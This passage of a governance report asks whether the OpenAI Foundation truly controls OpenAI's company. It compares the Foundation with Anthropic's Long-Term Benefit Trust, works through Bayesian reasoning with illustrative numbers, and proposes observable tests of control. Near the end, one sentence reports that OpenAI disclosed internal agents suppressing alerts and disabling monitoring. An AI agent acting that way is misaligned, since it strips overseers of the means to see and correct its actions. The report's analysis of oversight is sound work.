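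Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival, built a separate overseer into its structure. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes an independent body of five people with no financial stake in the company, who can choose and remove a growing number of its directors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), written by the lawyers who designed the trust and published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, describes its members as experts in AI and ethics. Anthropic announced that directors chosen by the trust became a majority of the board when Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drugmaker Novartis, joined.

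Anthropic's trust has less power than it appears to. When Anthropic filed to go public in October 2026, Fortune reported that a single share held through the seven co-founders' holding company carries 50.1 percent of the vote on almost everything except the trust's directors. The founders lose this control only if fewer than three of them remain in the holding company for 90 days.

| | OpenAI Foundation | Anthropic's trust |
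|---|---|---|
| Directors it chooses | All | A majority |
| Financial interest | About a quarter of the ordinary shares | None |
| Direct power over a model's release | Can halt it, through the Committee | None known |
| Control of most other shareholder votes | Spread among investors, staff and the Foundation | The founders |

Anthropic's trustees are more independent than the OpenAI Foundation but have less direct power. The trustees would lose no money if a model were delayed, and they can choose directors without judging their own work. But to stop a release, they would have to persuade the directors they chose, or replace them. The OpenAI Foundation can act directly and has the money to hire its own experts, but caution would reduce the value of its shares.

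Anthropic's trust is meant to balance the power of shareholders, but Anthropic said when it announced the trust that a large enough majority of them could change the trustees' powers without the trustees' consent. OpenAI's investors cannot do that to the Class N stock, which only the Foundation can give up.

If the directors chosen by the trust dismissed Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, he could apparently keep his part in the founders' 50.1 percent of the votes, and the founders could vote against the board on other matters. Altman has no comparable block of votes at OpenAI, and when its board dismissed him in 2023, he relied on support from the staff and Microsoft.

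Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is not publicly known to have removed a director or overruled the company's managers. Its members may have settled disagreements privately, or there may have been none, so its record is as hard to interpret as the OpenAI Foundation's. The Novo Nordisk Foundation's record is clearer only because its dispute with Novo Nordisk's directors became public.

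## What observable events would show that the Foundation is in control?

The OpenAI Foundation has never publicly fought its company the way Novo Nordisk's owner did, so outsiders must judge its control by smaller signs. Some of these are almost useless as evidence because they would appear whether or not the Foundation was in control.

### How much one sign can prove

An event is evidence of real control only if it would be less likely under nominal control. The Committee's two formal requests to delay a model are an example. All the numbers in this example are invented.

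Suppose an observer starts out thinking that real and nominal control are equally likely. The observer guesses that a committee with real control had an 80 percent chance of requesting two delays. A committee with only nominal control had a 50 percent chance, because managers sometimes want a delay themselves and don't mind who asks for it. By Bayes' rule, the probability of real control after learning of the delays is

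(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 0.62

The delays therefore raise the observer's confidence that the committee is more than nominal only from 50 percent to about 62 percent. An observer who thought a nominal committee had a 10 percent chance of requesting two delays would reach 89 percent. People who disagree about Kolter's testimony probably disagree mostly about how often a nominal committee would ask for delays anyway.

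Rarer events would be stronger evidence. Suppose that in any year a Foundation with real control had a 20 percent chance of publicly removing a company director, and one with nominal control had a 1 percent chance. A removal would raise an observer's confidence that control is real from 50 to 95 percent. A year without one would lower it only to about 45 percent, so the lack of a removal so far is weak evidence for the critics. Five such years would lower it to about 26 percent, which would give the critics' view reasonable support.

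### Six tests

| Event | Expected under real control | Expected under nominal control | Seen by December 2026 | How someone could fake it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A costly decision over managers' objection | Happens occasionally, and managers comply | Costly pauses come only from managers | Two delay requests, with no pushback | Managers let the Committee announce a pause they wanted anyway |
| Removal of a company director, or refusal of a candidate | Rare, for reasons tied to the mission | Directors leave only by choice | One resignation, no known removal | The Foundation presents a planned departure as a removal |
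| A published account of the Committee's delays | Dates, models and reasons | General remarks about briefings | Kolter's testimony in Musk's lawsuit | The Committee lists trivial delays |
| Oversight staff and lawyers of the Foundation's own | People who answer to the Committee | Staff for grants and administration | No known oversight staff or separate lawyers | The company lends people who will soon return to it |
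| An annual report that discloses failures | Covers mistakes in oversight | Late, or mostly good news | No report found | The company repeats faults that are already public |
| Class N powers intact after a public listing | Intact, with the Foundation's approvals published | Probably intact too, since they shield managers from shareholders | No listing yet | The powers stay the same while private contracts change |

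### Decisions that managers opposed

*ChatGPT Turns 4*, in The Free Press Journal, summarizes an essay that Altman and Brockman published with OpenAI at the end of November 2026. They wrote that in September the company had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models for safety and security work, and that this put it at a real competitive disadvantage. They also wrote that the company would give up on superintelligence altogether if building it meant that people lost control of the future. The pause is evidence of caution among managers, but evidence of the Foundation's control would have to come from a case in which the Foundation stopped managers who wanted to continue.

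The essay may help create such a case. OpenAI wants AI companies to show that they have sufficient safeguards before they pass each of a series of capability thresholds, and it thinks the criteria for the first threshold should focus on whether people can still monitor the models. It has promised to publish its progress on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, which it considers the most promising basis for the thresholds. Outsiders could then see a model approaching a threshold and ask whether the Committee had accepted the evidence on monitoring. If the Committee rejected evidence that managers had already published as sufficient, outsiders would know about the disagreement without leaked minutes.

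The Committee could also overrule managers on a smaller matter by making the company adopt clear procedures for working with outside experts. The dismissed safety researchers Korbak and colleagues wrote to the Committee that such procedures are themselves a safety mechanism, and that employees can no longer tell what conduct is allowed. This change would require executives who had just dismissed three people to accept a correction. Many staff would notice, since by the researchers' count 394 OpenAI employees signed "Pacing the Frontier".

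The board could also turn down a contract that benefits directors. About two months after the state agreements, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with Cerebras, a chip company in which Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo held shares. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, Altman's stakes in roughly nine companies that do business with OpenAI are worth more than $2 billion. Directors don't need to understand AI to refuse such a deal, and a refusal would be hard to fake because it would cost Altman money. But the board of any well-run company might do the same, and the Foundation has no veto over ordinary contracts, so a refusal would be better evidence of the directors' independence from Altman than of the Foundation's power.

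### Changes of director

Outsiders would notice if the Foundation removed a director, but probably not if it rejected a candidate. The California Attorney General's memorandum requires the company to have a Nominating & Governance Committee of independent directors. If that committee proposes candidates and the Foundation's board appoints them, a rejection would be good evidence that the Foundation was choosing for itself. However, Not For Private Gain found no public confirmation that the committee exists.

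Departures are also easy to misread, because a forced exit can look voluntary when a board lets an unwanted member resign quietly, as boards often do. Larry Summers, the only director known to have left since the recapitalization, resigned.

Removing a company director would be a use of the Foundation's power, but if the director had asked awkward questions about safety, the removal would suggest that the company controlled the Foundation. A removal therefore supports the view that the Foundation is in control only if the Foundation gives its reasons, or if other evidence shows who was unhappy with the director.

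### The Committee's own account

A published account of the two delays would let outsiders replace the illustration's invented 50 percent with a better guess. If managers had already planned to wait, a compliant committee could easily have made the same requests. If managers had announced a launch date and the Committee then found a fault that managers had missed, a compliant committee would probably have kept quiet.

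The Committee has some good reasons for secrecy. A report explaining why a model was unsafe might help attackers misuse it, and managers might be less frank in briefings if they expected the contents to become public. These reasons apply much more to details than to dates and outcomes. After every major release, the Committee could state whether it had reviewed the model, how long the review took, and whether it had asked for changes.

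Reporting on every release would also make the account harder to fake, because the Committee could not describe only its most impressive reviews and leave out the brief ones. Kolter's testimony is harder to fake because he gave it under oath and answered lawyers' questions. The nonprofit's board could add to that evidence by publishing its September 2024 resolution on the Committee's authority, as Not For Private Gain has asked.

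### Staff and lawyers of its own

In November 2025, Not For Private Gain proposed five indicators to watch over the first year. One was whether the company gave the nonprofit, and the Committee in particular, the staff and resources to oversee it. The public evidence is still almost all about grants. On October 1, 2026, the OpenAI Foundation's home page listed three priority programmes: curing diseases, resilience to AI, and civil society. It did not mention any work on overseeing the company.

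Hiring is one of the easier signs to fake, because engineers on loan from the company would look much like the Foundation's own staff. A budget that the Committee controls, long contracts, and a ban on staff returning to the company for some years would be more convincing. A job advertisement for an investigator who reports to Kolter would be informative even before anyone took the job.

California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face breach is an early test of whether the Foundation has its own lawyers. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names the Foundation and the company as defendants and refers to them together as "OpenAI", but their best defences may differ. The Foundation could argue that the company never told the Committee about the early warnings, while the company could argue that it kept the Committee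 informed and that the Committee raised no objection. A lawyer representing both could hardly make either argument without hurting the other client.

Anyone can look up which lawyers sign the Foundation's court papers and whether its answer to the complaint differs from the company's. The first public reply came from one spokesperson, who told the Associated Press what "we" had done since the incident. Related defendants often share lawyers to save money, so a joint defence would be only weak evidence that the Foundation's control is nominal. Separate lawyers would be weak evidence that its control is real, unless the company had chosen them. An answer blaming the company would be strong evidence that the Foundation does not simply follow the company's lead.

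### The September 2026 scorecard

Not For Private Gain has made the most systematic attempt to check OpenAI's conduct against its promises. In September 2026 it rated OpenAI on 20 commitments in the state agreements.

| Rating | Number | Commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant | 5 | Headquarters in California; Class N powers; an unchanged mission; publishing the Charter; the Committee's power to halt releases |
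| Presumed compliant | 8 | Foundation directors' duties; charitable assets in California; the six written approvals; the Committee's place in the Foundation; its chair's access; meetings with the states; 21 days' notice; yearly training |
| Partially compliant | 1 | Reducing risks to teenagers and others |
| Potentially noncompliant | 3 | The mission-only rule; staff and resources for the Foundation; an independent majority on the company's board |
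| Uncertain | 1 | Governance guidelines, conflict-of-interest policies and three independent committees |
| To be determined | 2 | A second director who serves only the Foundation; the annual public report |

The assessment's five signatories work for two advocacy groups, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and Encode AI. They campaigned for stronger nonprofit control and still think the recapitalization conflicts with the mission. This gives them some reason to grade harshly, so their favourable ratings deserve more trust than their unfavourable ones.

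The favourable ratings prove less than their number suggests. "Presumed compliant" means that nothing public points to a breach. For example, the public doesn't know how often OpenAI's leaders meet the attorneys general or what they discuss, and OpenAI has not confirmed that the Committee's contractual approval right remains in place. Of the five commitments rated plainly compliant, four concern an address, a class of stock, a mission statement and a web page, all of which would stay the same if the directors never met. Only the fifth rating, for the Committee's power to halt releases, depends on something the directors did, and it relies entirely on Kolter's testimony.

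Of the three ratings of "potentially noncompliant", the one for the mission-only rule has the weakest support. The rating for staff and resources is based on the lack of any visible oversight staff, and the one for independence on directors' business ties. Not For Private Gain infers its doubt about the mission-only rule from safety incidents, including the Hugging Face breach, but a bad safety decision does not show that anyone weighed shareholders' profits. Staff may have restarted the tests in July because they misunderstood the danger. To show that the rule was broken, an investigator would need evidence of what the directors or the Committee's members considered, such as minutes that mention revenue.

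The assessment came out shortly before Christiano joined the Foundation's board. His appointment meets one of the two commitments it had marked as still to be determined, at least on a loose reading of OpenAI's promise. Keeping all 20 promises would not prove that the Foundation is in control, because it could still approve everything the company proposed.

### The annual report

Paragraph 17 of the California memorandum requires the company to publish "fully public reports at least annually that demonstrate its progress toward its mission". Delaware law by itself requires a PBC only to give its shareholders a statement every two years. Counting from the recapitalization, the first report was due around October 28, 2026. Web and news searches in early December found no such report.

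OpenAI may not think the report is late. The paragraph sets no date for the first report, and the company could argue that it should cover all of 2026 and appear early in 2027. Not For Private Gain expected it in the autumn of 2026. The observer in the illustration might think a board with real control would have made the company report by December 70 percent of the time, and a nominal one 50 percent of the time. In that case, the missing report lowers the estimate from 62 to about 49 percent. That would cancel the effect of the two delays, though an observer who accepts OpenAI's possible argument should adjust by less.

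Not For Private Gain asked for the report to cover eight topics. Without a report, the best available option is to compare those topics with what OpenAI and its directors have disclosed elsewhere.

| Topic requested | What the public can already learn |
|---|---|
| What counts as a "safety and security" decision | No definition |
| When and how the Committee used its authority | Two formal delay requests, without dates or models |
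| Resources for the Committee | Nothing specific |
| How the Committee learned of incidents | "Regularly briefing" on new controls by July 21, 2026 |
| How dual directors manage conflicting duties | The training requirement, but no actual case |
| How the company would stop competing with a safer project and assist it | The promise in the Charter, but no plan |
| Whether the Foundation's powers would survive a public listing | No confirmation |
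| How the company's board decides who is independent | No standard |

OpenAI has partly answered the questions about the Committee's delays and briefings, in both cases because of outside pressure from a trial and a security breach. An attorney in the Delaware attorney general's office called the Charter "one of the key concessions" in the deal, according to Not For Private Gain's November 2025 statement. The question about the Charter may be the easiest to answer with a slogan, but a serious answer would say who decides that a rival is close enough to AGI, and careful enough, for OpenAI to stop competing and help it. The essay by Altman and Brockman favours shared standards so that cautious companies don't fall behind, which is different from giving up the race to help a rival.

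OpenAI could satisfy paragraph 17 without answering any of these questions. The word "progress" encourages the company to report good news, and because the company writes the report, the Foundation's view need not appear. Ebrahim (2026) writes that a public benefit corporation's board decides what to disclose about the benefits and harms the company causes. A Foundation in real control could require the report to include a chapter by the Committee, or publish its own report if the company refused.

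Disclosing failures would be a good sign of the Foundation's control only if they were failures of oversight. OpenAI already publishes embarrassing facts about its models. In October 2026 it disclosed that agents working inside the company had suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring, and California's attorney general quoted the disclosure against it. Repeating such disclosures in an annual report would be easy. It would mean much more to report that the Committee first heard about the warnings of late May in July, or that two directors had voted to delay a model and lost, because such facts would embarrass the directors who approved the report.

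### The public listing

In November 2026 Brockman said he thought OpenAI could go public in 2027, according to Mint's *OpenAI had ‘rough’ first half of year before coding takeoff, Brockman Says*. A listing would test the Foundation's control, because anyone could then check whether it still holds Class N stock and can still appoint every director.

Losing those powers would be strong evidence against the Foundation's control, but keeping them would be only weak evidence for it, because managers may be happy to leave the stock where it is. To continue the illustration, suppose the powers had a 95 percent chance of surviving under real control and a 75 percent chance under nominal control. An observer who initially put the probability of real control at 50 percent would raise it to about 56 percent if the powers survived and lower it to about 17 percent if they did not.

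The bargaining before the listing would reveal more than its result. If investors asked for new voting rights or a narrower Committee, and the Foundation refused and accepted a lower price, it would be giving up money for the mission. Not For Private Gain calls for the Foundation to publish any of the six written approvals that the listing needs. An approval that gave reasons and conditions would be evidence that the board had deliberated, while a one-line consent from a board with nine dual directors would suggest a formality.

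The listing documents should also be more reliable than an annual mission report, because investors can sue over false statements in them. The documents will have to describe deals in which directors have a personal interest, such as those with companies that Altman partly owns. US rules would also require OpenAI to file many of its important contracts, probably including the one that gives the Committee its approval right, although OpenAI could ask to keep parts of that contract private.

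Two parties can normally amend a contract whenever they both agree, and nine people sit on the boards of both parties to this one. The Foundation has to notify California before any material change to the Committee's authority, but the state can't veto the change.
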